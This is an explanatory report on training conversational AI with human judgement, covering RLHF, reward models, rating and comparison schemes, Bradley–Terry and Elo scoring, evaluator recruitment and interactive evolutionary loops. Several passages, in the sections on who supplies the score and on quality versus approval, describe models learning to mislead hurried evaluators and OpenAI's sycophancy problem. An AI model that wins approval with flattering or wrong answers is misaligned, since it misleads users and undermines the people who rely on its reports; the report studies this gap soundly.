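# Using people as the reward signal in training conversational AI

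## How human judgement drives a training loop

In training on human judgement, people assess what an AI system produces, and developers change the system so that it produces more of what those people approve. Its best-known use is in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build a chatbot on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Prediction alone does not make a good conversational partner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, before further training. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it produced the name George W. Bush and then continued with governors, gambling law and scraps of calendar data, like a badly scraped web page. Another model, which had been trained further, answered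 in two sentences.

That further training is called post-training. Developers usually begin by giving the model good answers to imitate. Then they have it write its own answers and adjust it based on how those answers are judged. When people do the judging, the technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. RLHF was central to the success of the first ChatGPT. Lambert describes it as now only one part of post-training, alongside imitation and training on problems whose answers a program can check.

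### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a tenant types that their landlord is keeping the deposit because of scuff marks on a wall, and asks whether that is allowed.

First, the policy writes two replies to the question. "Policy" is the standard word for the system in training, seen as a rule that turns the conversation so far into a next reply. The rule involves chance, so the same question can produce different replies. Here, one reply explains that landlords generally cannot charge for ordinary wear, adds that the details depend on where the tenant lives, and suggests asking for an itemised list of deductions. The other is shorter and warmer, and states flatly that the landlord has broken the law.

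Next, an evaluator reads both replies and picks the careful one. An evaluator is any person whose judgement of an output goes into training. Here, that might be a paid rater, a housing lawyer or the tenant.

The judgement then becomes a number, because a training algorithm cannot do much with an answer like "the first one, because it doesn't overpromise". In the simplest scheme, the chosen reply gets a 1 and the other a 0.

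Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that replies like the chosen one become slightly more likely and replies like the rejected one slightly less. A single judgement has almost no effect, but the changes add up over many thousands of conversations and can carry over to questions no evaluator saw, such as a dispute about a parking fine.

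*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar process for training ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates the responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The rating combines several signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and the weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model. An update in April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users. A person's verdict on the tenant's question might therefore be the whole score or a small part of it.

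### Who supplies the score

The phrase "human feedback" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in how close people stand to the training.

In direct human reward, the most literal approach, a person's judgement of a reply is the score for that reply, so the policy learns nothing from a reply until someone has judged it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to early work in which people rewarded a learning program themselves, and distinguishes it from the methods that later became known as RLHF.

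Those later methods put a reward model between the people and the policy. A reward model is a second AI model that learns from past human judgements to predict how people would judge something new. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out a version of this method that chatbot developers later used. People compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and picked the better one. The project's public dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on people's choices, then trained the policy to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Nobody read the summaries as the policy wrote them during this last stage, but the researchers could ask their evaluators to judge fresh samples and repeat the cycle.

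Developers can also replace human scoring entirely with an automated judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a simple rule checked it against the known solution. For programming problems, software ran the model's code against tests. Where no rule can check the answers, developers often use a language model instructed to grade them as the automated judge.

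Most human feedback training uses a reward model, rather than people, to score replies as the conversational model learns. The human raters did their work earlier, on other replies. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) state in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that keeping people in the loop costs too much, so most RLHF pipelines optimise a cheaper automatic substitute.

The label can also mislead about who made the judgements. DeepSeek trained what it called a helpfulness reward model for general conversation on 66,000 pairs of responses, but one of its own language models judged them, comparing each pair four times with the responses in random order. In this report's terms that is an automated judge, because no person judged the responses. It is hard to establish how common this substitution is among leading developers. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI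 judgements behind the latest models is unknown.

### Two ways to change the policy

Two main families of methods use the score to train the model, and they differ in what the score applies to.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy towards the replies that earned the most reward, where reward is the number that training tries to increase. In conversation, the policy usually receives one reward for a whole reply, not one for each word. In R1-Zero's training, for example, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question. The algorithm took each answer's reward, subtracted the average for the 16, and divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The update then made answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. If all 16 had earned the same reward, the policy would have learned nothing from the comparison. Unlike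 imitation, reinforcement learning lets the policy learn from its own bad answers as well as its good ones, and nobody has to write the ideal reply.

Unlike reinforcement learning, evolution works on a population of candidates, which might be complete models or different sets of written instructions for one model. It gives each candidate a score called its fitness, keeps the fittest, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. Fitness can be relative, so it is enough to know that one candidate is better than another, which a person can judge at a glance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) puts the contrast in biological terms: reinforcement learning strengthens a single action, while evolution evaluates whole "patterns of life".

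For a long time few researchers thought evolution practical for large language models, because there are too many parameters to vary blindly. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed otherwise with a variant that blends candidates instead of discarding the losers. In each round they made 30 copies of a model and added small random changes to every parameter of each copy. They scored the copies, then moved the original model towards the changes that had scored above average and away from those that had scored below. In symbols, the new parameters are

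θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

where θ stands for the current parameters, N for the number of copies, εₙ for the random change to copy n, Zₙ for that copy's fitness relative to the others, and α for the size of the step.

The method was tested on a puzzle in which the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Qwen-2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, went from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning run on the same model. The scores came from an automatic check, so the experiment does not test how evolution copes with human judgement, and an arithmetic puzzle is very different from conversation. The population size of 30 still matters, because earlier work of this kind used populations of 10,000 or more, too many for any group of evaluators to keep up with. Interest has grown since, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) lists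 a series of follow-up studies and calls the approach an attractive alternative to reinforcement learning.

### Quality, approval and the training score

The discussion that follows uses three quantities that are easy to confuse. Wen and colleagues gave them separate symbols for an experiment on models that win approval for wrong answers.

True quality, written R*, is what the developers really want, such as a correct answer. In practice somebody still has to determine it, and Wen and colleagues have in mind experts working without a time limit, often with several experts' judgements pooled. This is too expensive for large-scale training.

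In practice, developers collect approval, or R-human, from evaluators. These are typically individuals who are short of time, and their approval reflects their mistakes and biases.

The training algorithm adjusts the model to increase the training score, R-train. In most RLHF, this score is the output of a reward model, which is a proxy for human approval and so shares its weaknesses.

In the tenant example, a hurried evaluator might pick the warm reply that says the landlord broke the law. Approval would then be high, and a reward model trained on many such choices would give similar replies a high score. The advice may still be wrong where the tenant lives, in which case its true quality is low regardless of the approval and the score.

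How far the training score, human approval and true quality can diverge depends on where the reward comes from. When people reward the model directly, the score is their approval, so the only gap is between approval and true quality. A reward model adds a second gap, between what people would approve and what it predicts they would approve. An automated judge removes approval from training entirely, leaving the gap between the judge's score and true quality. That gap is almost zero for a sum with a known answer but may be larger for advice to a tenant.

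The two gaps also need different remedies. Collecting more judgements makes a reward model better at predicting its evaluators, but doesn't correct errors those evaluators share. If hurried people tend to prefer confident legal advice, a reward model trained on a million of their judgements will learn that preference more exactly than one trained on a thousand.

True quality is easier to define for some requests than for others. A legal answer can be wrong, but there is no single correct way to console someone whose dog has died, and the quality of that message may mean little more than that people approve of it after thinking it over. Lambert makes a related point about comparisons, that the winning answer is often better than the alternative without being correct in any absolute sense.

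### Why use people, and what it costs

Developers train conversational AI on human judgement, even though evaluators can be hurried and fallible, because quality in conversation is far easier to recognise than to specify. Nobody has written a formula for a helpful, tactful and honest reply, but most people can tell which of two replies comes closer.

The argument for training on human judgement predates its use in chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered how to write a reward function for a robot that scrambles eggs. Any simple formula over the robot's sensors would probably reward some behaviour that satisfies the formula but ruins the eggs. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, and they used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about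 an hour of human feedback.

Stiennon and colleagues found the same difficulty in text. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure for summaries, had drawn criticism for matching human judgements poorly. People judged summaries optimised for the researchers' reward model to be better than those optimised for ROUGE. Evaluators also preferred the summaries of a small model trained on human judgement to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human-written summaries. Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, but most of it remained after a correction for length. Kaufmann and colleagues add a general reason to prefer judging over demonstrating. A system that learns by copying struggles to outperform the person it copies, while an evaluator can recognise work better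 than their own.

Human scoring takes a lot of time. If a training run needs scores for 1,000,000 answers and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the scoring takes about 8,300 hours, which is four years of forty-hour weeks, without holidays, for one person. In 30 seconds, a person can notice that a reply is rude or off the point, but looking up tenancy law, for example, would take much longer.

A million answers is a realistic number for a training run. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total. Automatic checks scored these answers, and people taking 30 seconds per answer would have needed about 44,000 hours. An evolutionary loop with human judges also takes a lot of their time. If each of 30 candidate models answers 100 questions, a single generation needs 3,000 judgements, or 25 hours of reading at the same rate.

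Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs around a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. At those rates, a million preferences would cost at least about $1 million from people and less than $10,000 from a model.

Christiano and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. Their evaluators compared video clips one or two seconds long, so each judgement took only three to five seconds. Even so, the researchers asked for judgements on less than 1% of what their system did, and used a learned prediction of people's preferences for the rest.

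## Collecting judgements and turning them into numbers

Human judgements are expensive, so developers have to decide what to ask of each evaluator. Someone who has read two replies about a withheld deposit could pick the better one, rate each out of seven, explain what is wrong with the worse one, or rewrite it. These are all solicited judgements, given on request, whereas implicit feedback comes from observing what people do.

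*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models each human judgement as a choice from a set of options. A person comparing two replies chooses one of them, a person rating a reply chooses a number, and a person correcting a reply chooses from all possible replies. A judgement can carry more information when the set is larger, but it is usually harder to make.

### Ratings and approval

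Evaluators can rate each reply on a fixed scale, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. A rating records how good the evaluator thinks the reply is, not just whether it is better than another one. Rating many replies also takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Thirty replies need 30 ratings but 435 comparisons. The chip company NVIDIA chose ratings for this reason in *HelpSteer* (2023), the first in a series of public datasets of human judgements.

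The main weakness of ratings is that people use scales differently, so one evaluator's 5 may be another's 3. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to both rate and compare Chinese paintings. The experts ordered the paintings more consistently when they compared them, and the advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. People probably also use scales differently when judging chat, although that is a different task from judging paintings.

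Evaluators also mostly give high scores. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate replies from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. About 80% of the replies scored above 4, and many got a 7, which makes it hard to distinguish good replies from excellent ones.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected ratings for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* with a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor later ratings on earlier ones. The researchers accepted that ratings are noisier and more tiring to give than comparisons. In return, they learned how strongly people felt and could still convert the ratings into rankings, whereas rankings cannot be converted into ratings.

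A single overall score can also hide important faults. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that refusing to answer lowered evaluators' overall scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. Asking about accuracy separately helps only partly, because evaluators also marked down the factual accuracy of answers that did not fit the question, although the facts were no worse.

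The simplest rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It takes a second and needs only one reply, so it suits ordinary users. Lambert describes it as one of the most common ways to collect feedback on models in public use. It carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, while a seven-point rating can carry up to 2.8 bits. A barely acceptable reply and a superb one can get the same thumbs-up, and each person decides what counts as acceptable.

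### Comparisons and rankings

In a pairwise comparison, an evaluator picks the better of two replies, so evaluators don't need to share a rating scale. Each choice provides at most one bit of information, and it doesn't record how much better the chosen reply was or whether either reply was any good.

Developers can record roughly how strongly an evaluator prefers a reply by offering graded options. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) let evaluators call either reply slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid. Evaluators had also rated each reply's helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two replies had the same rating, evaluators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison picked up differences that the rating missed. Lambert notes that some early projects collected eight levels of preference but then reduced them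 to a winner and a loser for training.

Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. Bansal and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same result for only about 41% of 500 pairs. In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, but in about 14% of all pairs the preference reversed. In one example, evaluators who compared two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while evaluators who gave ratings marked the denser reply down for its density.

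Whether people rate replies or compare them can change which system looks best. In one study, researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by the automated judge GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 replies. They then measured how often each system's replies beat those of a reference model. When people compared replies directly, the system built on comparisons improved on the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the one built on ratings by 5.3. When people rated replies instead, the system built on comparisons improved by 4.3 points and the one built on ratings by 5.

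In a ranking, an evaluator puts several replies in order. Four replies have 24 possible orders, so ranking them can provide up to 4.6 bits of information. The ranking also implies a result for each of the six pairs. These results are less reliable than six comparisons by different people, because an evaluator who misreads one reply can get three pairs wrong. The evaluator also has to keep all four replies in mind.

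### Critiques and corrections

A written critique can identify what a score leaves out, such as which sentence in a reply overstates a tenant's rights. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked evaluators to write 50 to 250 words on each reply. Every critique had to open by stating whether the reply was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, which also gave the researchers a rating. The rest of the text has no obvious numerical value. The researchers used it to train one model to write critiques and another to revise replies in response.

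Critiques depend on what evaluators notice. For *Shepherd* (2023), a model trained to criticise other models' answers, researchers told evaluators to ignore minor slips such as missing punctuation. They also gave evaluators a correct answer to help them find errors, which is possible only when one is already available.

Corrections require the most work from the evaluator. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the evaluator has to imagine a better version before describing or producing it. Corrections therefore lose much of the advantage that judging has over demonstrating. However, a correction shows exactly what to change, and it implies a comparison, since the editor presumably prefers the new version.

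*HelpSteer3* has critiques of 81,642 replies but corrections of only 14,461. A separate group of editors made the corrections, using the critiques as instructions. Early on, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they disliked. These edits shortened replies by an average of 122 characters, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it.

### Designing the task

Some faults, such as repetition and contradiction, appear only over a conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowd workers talk to earlier chatbots and judge them in several ways. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well when the models clearly differed in how well their replies fitted the conversation. Comparing whole conversations was better for differences that emerged gradually, such as in the average length of replies.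 No method was best in every case. People judging a whole conversation also have to rely on memory, and they tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end.

A verdict on a whole conversation is harder to learn from than a verdict on a single reply, because it does not identify which reply deserved the credit. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgements of both single turns and whole conversations. AI agents wrote both sides of these conversations, including the user's. Models trained to predict the judgements did better with turn-by-turn verdicts.

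According to Lambert, developers normally ask evaluators to judge only the last reply in a conversation. If they ask at every turn, the conversation continues from the reply the evaluator chose. Lambert also raises the unresolved question of whether the person who wrote a message should judge the reply to it. Someone who has just stated an opinion may favour a reply that agrees with it.

Whoever collects the judgements must also decide whether to allow draws. Visitors to Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply or declare a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30–40% of the votes in three Arena datasets were draws. Draws were more common on questions that an AI model had labelled very easy or highly objective, and had little to do with how closely matched the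 two models were. A draw may therefore mean only that both models could answer the question.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* removed the "equally good" option so that evaluators had to choose. Even so, the verdicts averaged to zero for 22% of samples, and it dropped these ties from training. Forcing a choice makes people look more closely, but those with no preference still have to pick a reply. If many of them pick the longer one, the data will contain a preference for length that few of them hold.

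Hiding which system wrote each reply prevents people from voting for a brand. The order of the replies can also matter, so Smith and colleagues randomised it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, people preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have appeared second more often, or evaluators may have favoured what they read last. Style is still visible when the systems are anonymous, so Kirk and colleagues told all their models to stay within 50 words to keep length from swaying people.

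They also gave people no definition of a good reply, because they wanted to record how people's values differ. Commercial projects usually do provide guidance, and Lambert describes intricate instructions covering priorities and corner cases. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required evaluators to penalise replies in the wrong language and check whether computer code contained enough explanatory comments. Detailed guidelines make verdicts more uniform, but they also make them partly reflect the developer's idea of a good reply.

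Some projects screen both evaluators and their verdicts. Evaluators for the original *HelpSteer* took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample replies. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the contractor removed people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers collected up to five verdicts on each reply and kept the three that agreed most. This filters out careless verdicts, and the *HelpSteer3* team found that the outlying verdicts it inspected tended to be mistaken. But the same rule would also discard the verdict of an evaluator who spotted an error that four others missed.

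Evaluators also need time and a way to check facts. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses votes from people who compared AI-built websites, and keeps a vote only if the person spent between one and ten minutes trying the sites. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, evaluators could search the web but not use language models, which would have partly automated their judgements. Checking is expensive, since at $50 an hour a 30-second judgement costs about 42 cents and a ten-minute one costs more than $8.

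### The Bradley–Terry model

A pile of verdicts saying that one reply beat another is not yet a set of scores. The usual way to get scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score s and assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

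The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance. If A is one point ahead, it should win about 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, about 88%.

The formula also works in reverse. If 70% of evaluators prefer A, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing.

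If B beats a third reply, C, 60% of the time, the gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.25. The model then predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

Real comparisons rarely fit together so neatly. Suppose people do compare A with C, and A wins only 65% of the time. No set of three scores can match all three results exactly, so a computer finds the scores that make the observed results most probable. With 100 comparisons of each pair, those scores are about 0.84 for A, 0.21 for B and 0 for C.

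| Pair | Observed wins for the first reply | Wins the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 65% |
| B against C | 60% | 55% |
| A against C | 65% | 70% |

A reward model learns scores in much the same way, but computes them from the text of a reply. For each comparison, training reduces −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the evaluator's choice. If the model scored the chosen reply 0.85 higher than the other, this penalty is 0.36. If it scored the chosen reply 0.85 lower, the penalty is 1.21 and the correction is larger.

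Because the model gives each reply a single number, it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. If A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, its best fit gives all three the same score. The model also assumes that evaluators are interchangeable. If A wins 70% of comparisons with B, everyone might slightly prefer A, or 70% of people might love it and the rest hate it, but the model gives A the same score in both cases.

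*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that the share of people who choose a reply does not measure how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone would prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements the same large gap in score. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any two replies, so a reward model has to infer the share from similar cases.

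One proposal is to ask evaluators how much they would pay to get the better reply. Five evaluators gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less error than one trained on comparisons alone. That test favours the method, since the model was predicting the same kind of answer it had learned from, and the payments were hypothetical. The objection to plain comparisons is still sound, because a developer who records only which reply won cannot tell a serious error from a trivial one.

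*HelpSteer2-Preference* directly tests how much the form of feedback matters for reward models. On the RewardBench benchmark, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, a standard Bradley–Terry model 91.5, and one that gave more weight to strong preferences 92.7. Training the ratings model further on weighted comparisons raised its score to 93.7. The differences are small, and Wang and colleagues later stopped using RewardBench because top models were scoring close to the maximum and quirks in its answers could reveal the right choice. Still, the result suggests that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information.

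### Elo-style ratings

The same mathematics can rank whole systems. Arpad Elo's rating system, originally for chess players, updates two ratings after each contest. The expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

and A's new rating is r_A + K(y − E_A), where y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. K sets the size of the change. This is the Bradley–Terry curve on a different scale, on which a 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 points. If K is 20, a favourite with that lead gains 6 points for winning and loses 14 for losing.

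Elo ratings depend on the order in which votes arrive. Tang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena moved to a version of Bradley–Terry because it was more stable. They also tested leaving ratings unchanged after a draw instead of moving them closer together. Across four rating systems, this improved predictions of later votes by an average of 0.5–3% in relative terms.

These methods can rank many systems from relatively few direct contests. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a public Arena dataset with 140,000 human verdicts on more than 1,200 pairs of models, an average of fewer than 120 per pair. The methods also account for the strength of opponents, which a raw win rate does not. *DSArena* (2026) uses 2,038 human votes to rank AI systems for data analysis. Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its contests and was rated 1,858, while GPT-5.6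 Sol won 78.6% and was rated 1,725. On the usual Elo scale, that 133-point gap would mean that Claude Opus 5 should win about 68% of contests between the two.

### Who the evaluators are

Volunteers on sites like Arena ask about things that interest them and judge the replies. This gives developers a wide range of realistic questions, but nobody checks whether a voter knows the subject, and some people may try to manipulate the rankings. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that this kind of voting rewards replies for seeming helpful and does little to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety.

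Crowd workers are paid members of the public whom researchers recruit through online platforms. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for their 2023 study and paid them £9 an hour. Even this unusually broad group was disproportionately white, Western and educated, and included only English speakers.

As models have improved, developers have turned to specialists. For example, NVIDIA's 2023 dataset used about 200 evaluators in the United States, while its *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset used more than 6,400 across 77 countries and regions. Evaluators for scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and those for programming questions needed software engineering experience.

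Pay varies widely. On 5 December 2026, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page on the job board AITraining.jobs, listed a median rate of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35–$150. These jobs include writing and recording data as well as judging replies. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, lists rates from $24 to $300 for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October. At that rate, ten minutes checking the tenant's question would cost $67. All of these are advertised rates, and workers may not get steady hours.

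Besides judging replies, specialists increasingly write the standards for judging them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), reports that companies worried that chatbots trained on people's ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable. Programming, where automatic tests can check the work, was an exception. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in fields without such tests. Developers can apply the same criteria to any number of replies instead of collecting a separate verdict on each.

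Mercor, one of the companies that supply these professionals, was valued at $10 billion in 2025 and says about 30,000 people work through its platform each week. 凤凰网 follows a writer using the name Katya, who joined a project where hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and criteria. Each task took several hours. The project paused after two days and was soon cancelled. She was then assigned to assess real conversations with a chatbot, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

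Developers who buy judgements have to plan for timing as well as cost. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 and typically delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers often discard much of the early data while they and the contractor refine the instructions. Judgements are most useful when they concern replies from the model in training or a closely related one, so data that arrives before the developer is ready to use it can become outdated.

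## Evolutionary loops in which people choose the survivors

An evolutionary loop uses each human judgement immediately to decide which candidates survive. Researchers were building such loops, called interactive evolutionary computation, decades before chatbots. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers and defined the technique as evolutionary computation that optimises a system according to people's subjective evaluation.

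### From biomorphs to hearing aids

A program creates a set of candidates, often at random, and shows them to a person, who picks the ones they like. The program then makes new candidates, either by changing a chosen one slightly (mutation) or by mixing two (recombination), and shows the new set. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. Nobody has to define what makes a candidate good, and the person doesn't need to know how the candidates work.

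The biologist Richard Dawkins started the field with a program that drew branching figures called biomorphs, which he described in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. A few numbers served as genes and controlled how many branches a figure had and the angles between them. A user could arrive at shapes that looked like insects by repeatedly choosing a figure and breeding from it.

In the Japanese version of the survey, Takagi (2002) counted two papers on the method from the 1980s, five from 1991 and 57 from 1999. Much of the early work was computer art, and engineering followed. One program showed 20 abstract images per generation and bred the next from the user's favourites. Another improvised jazz while a listener pressed one button for good passages and another for bad ones. The method suits hearing aids especially well, because only the wearer knows how well they can hear. In tests, wearers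 who chose between settings by ear rated the result higher than settings from a conventional fitting method.

People are inconsistent, and may like a picture less the second time they see it. Takagi reports that simulated fluctuations of this kind had almost no effect on how well the search converged. The main reason is that any two results a person cannot tell apart count as equally good, which makes the target broad. Treating such results as equal works for pictures but is a weakness for a chatbot's legal advice, because two replies can read equally well when only one is right.

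### Fatigue and its remedies

The person judging the candidates gets tired and bored long before the computer has finished searching. Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, give the usual limits as 10–20 candidates and 10–20 generations, or at most 400 evaluations. For comparison, they ran simulated searches with 128 candidates for 100 generations, or 12,800 evaluations.

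A screen can show many pictures at once, but a person has to hear sounds one after another and remember them, so a round can include fewer sounds than pictures. Chatbot replies are more like sounds in this respect. Because there are so few generations, each one has to search more widely. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that interactive systems typically use higher mutation rates and smaller populations.

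One remedy is surrogate fitness, in which a model learns from the person's past choices and does some of the choosing. The person might judge ten candidates, and the model would then pick the survivors for several generations before the person judges again. The model resembles a reward model, but it may learn from just one person in one session. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) notes that the person loses immediate control and that the model can follow the latest choices too closely or not closely enough.

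Another remedy is to make each judgement easier by showing only two candidates at a time. In a knockout tournament, the winner of each pair goes through to the next round, and a candidate's fitness is the number of matches it played. These scores are cruder than those from comparing every candidate with every other, because a very good candidate that meets the eventual champion in the first round gets the same fitness as the worst one.

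Takagi and Pallez proposed a different use of pairs, based on differential evolution. The program makes a new candidate by taking the difference between two existing ones, adding part of it to a third, and mixing the result with a parent. The person compares the new candidate with that parent and keeps the better one. They tested this on a simulated user, a mathematical function with four overlapping peaks. With 16 candidates, the method became significantly better than its rivals after about 10 generations on the simplest task and about 40 on the harder ones. Most real users would stop before 40 generations, so they would not benefit from the faster convergence on the harder tasks.

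Many people can also share the work of choosing. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) describes systems that let users continue from promising results that others have found. It also describes starting with good candidates instead of random ones. Its own system searches only one class of images, such as faces or shoes, so that users waste less time on meaningless ones. Games have collected choices without explicitly asking for them. In *Petalz*, a Facebook game, players bred the flowers they liked for their gardens, and their gardening served as the measure of fitness. When tastes differ, sharing the work can eliminate a candidate that a minority would love in favor of one that most people find acceptable.

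### What can evolve in a chatbot

The easiest part of a chatbot to evolve is its prompt, the written instructions the model receives before or with the user's message. A prompt can describe a task or a persona, such as a patient housing adviser who asks where the tenant lives before answering. Changing it requires no retraining, and people can read the winning prompt to see what they have selected. A language model can mutate and combine prompts, and nearly all the results are at least sensible instructions. *Deep Interactive Evolution* addressed the problem of nonsensical variants in images by restricting them to faces or shoes.

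People can also choose among whole models. During development, a company usually has several versions trained on different data or with different settings, and people can compare their replies. The company introduces variation, the equivalent of mutation, when it trains the next set.

Evolving a model's parameters directly is much harder with human judges. Small random changes to billions of numbers mostly produce copies whose replies are very hard to tell apart. If people prefer one copy's replies 65% of the time, about 85 comparisons are enough to detect the difference reliably by ordinary statistical standards, but detecting a 51% preference takes nearly 20,000. The method that Qiu and colleagues used does not depend on certainty about any single copy, because it pools weak evidence from all of them, but errors in the judgements still affect every update. Even before allowing for errors,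 100 generations with 30 copies and 3,000 judgements per generation would take about 2,500 hours of judging.

### A knockout between eight prompts

Suppose a developer wants to find the best of eight prompts for a tenancy adviser. Evaluators compare two replies, one from each of two prompts, and pick the one from the better prompt 65% of the time. A knockout tournament takes seven matches: four in the first round, two semi-finals and a final.

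The best prompt has to win three matches in a row. With one evaluator per match, the chance of that is 0.65³, or about 27%, so the best prompt usually loses. Picking at random would find the best prompt 12.5% of the time, so the seven judgements slightly more than double the chance of success.

If five evaluators judge each match independently and the majority decides, the better prompt wins when at least three of them choose it. The probability is

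10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.765

and the chance of winning three matches rises to 0.765³, or about 45%. That takes 35 judgements instead of seven. Going further gets expensive. To give the best prompt a 90% chance of winning, the developer would need about 35 evaluators per match, or 245 judgements in total.

These figures assume that the evaluators make independent mistakes. If all five make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 27%. The example also simplifies by using 65% for every pair. In practice, evaluators would find it harder to tell the best prompt from a close rival and easier to tell it from a terrible one.

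A developer who plans to keep breeding prompts doesn't need to identify the best one in every generation. If all four first-round winners survive and become parents, the best prompt only has to win once, which it does 65% of the time with one evaluator per match. Stopping after the first round also takes four judgements instead of seven.

### Experiments with prompts and text

*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents APOHF, an algorithm for finding a good prompt from paired comparisons alone. The user supplies some examples of a task, and ChatGPT writes 200 candidate instructions from them. APOHF combines the comparisons with surrogate fitness, and its selection step could work inside an evolutionary loop. The method is not strictly evolutionary, because all the candidates exist from the start and nothing mutates.

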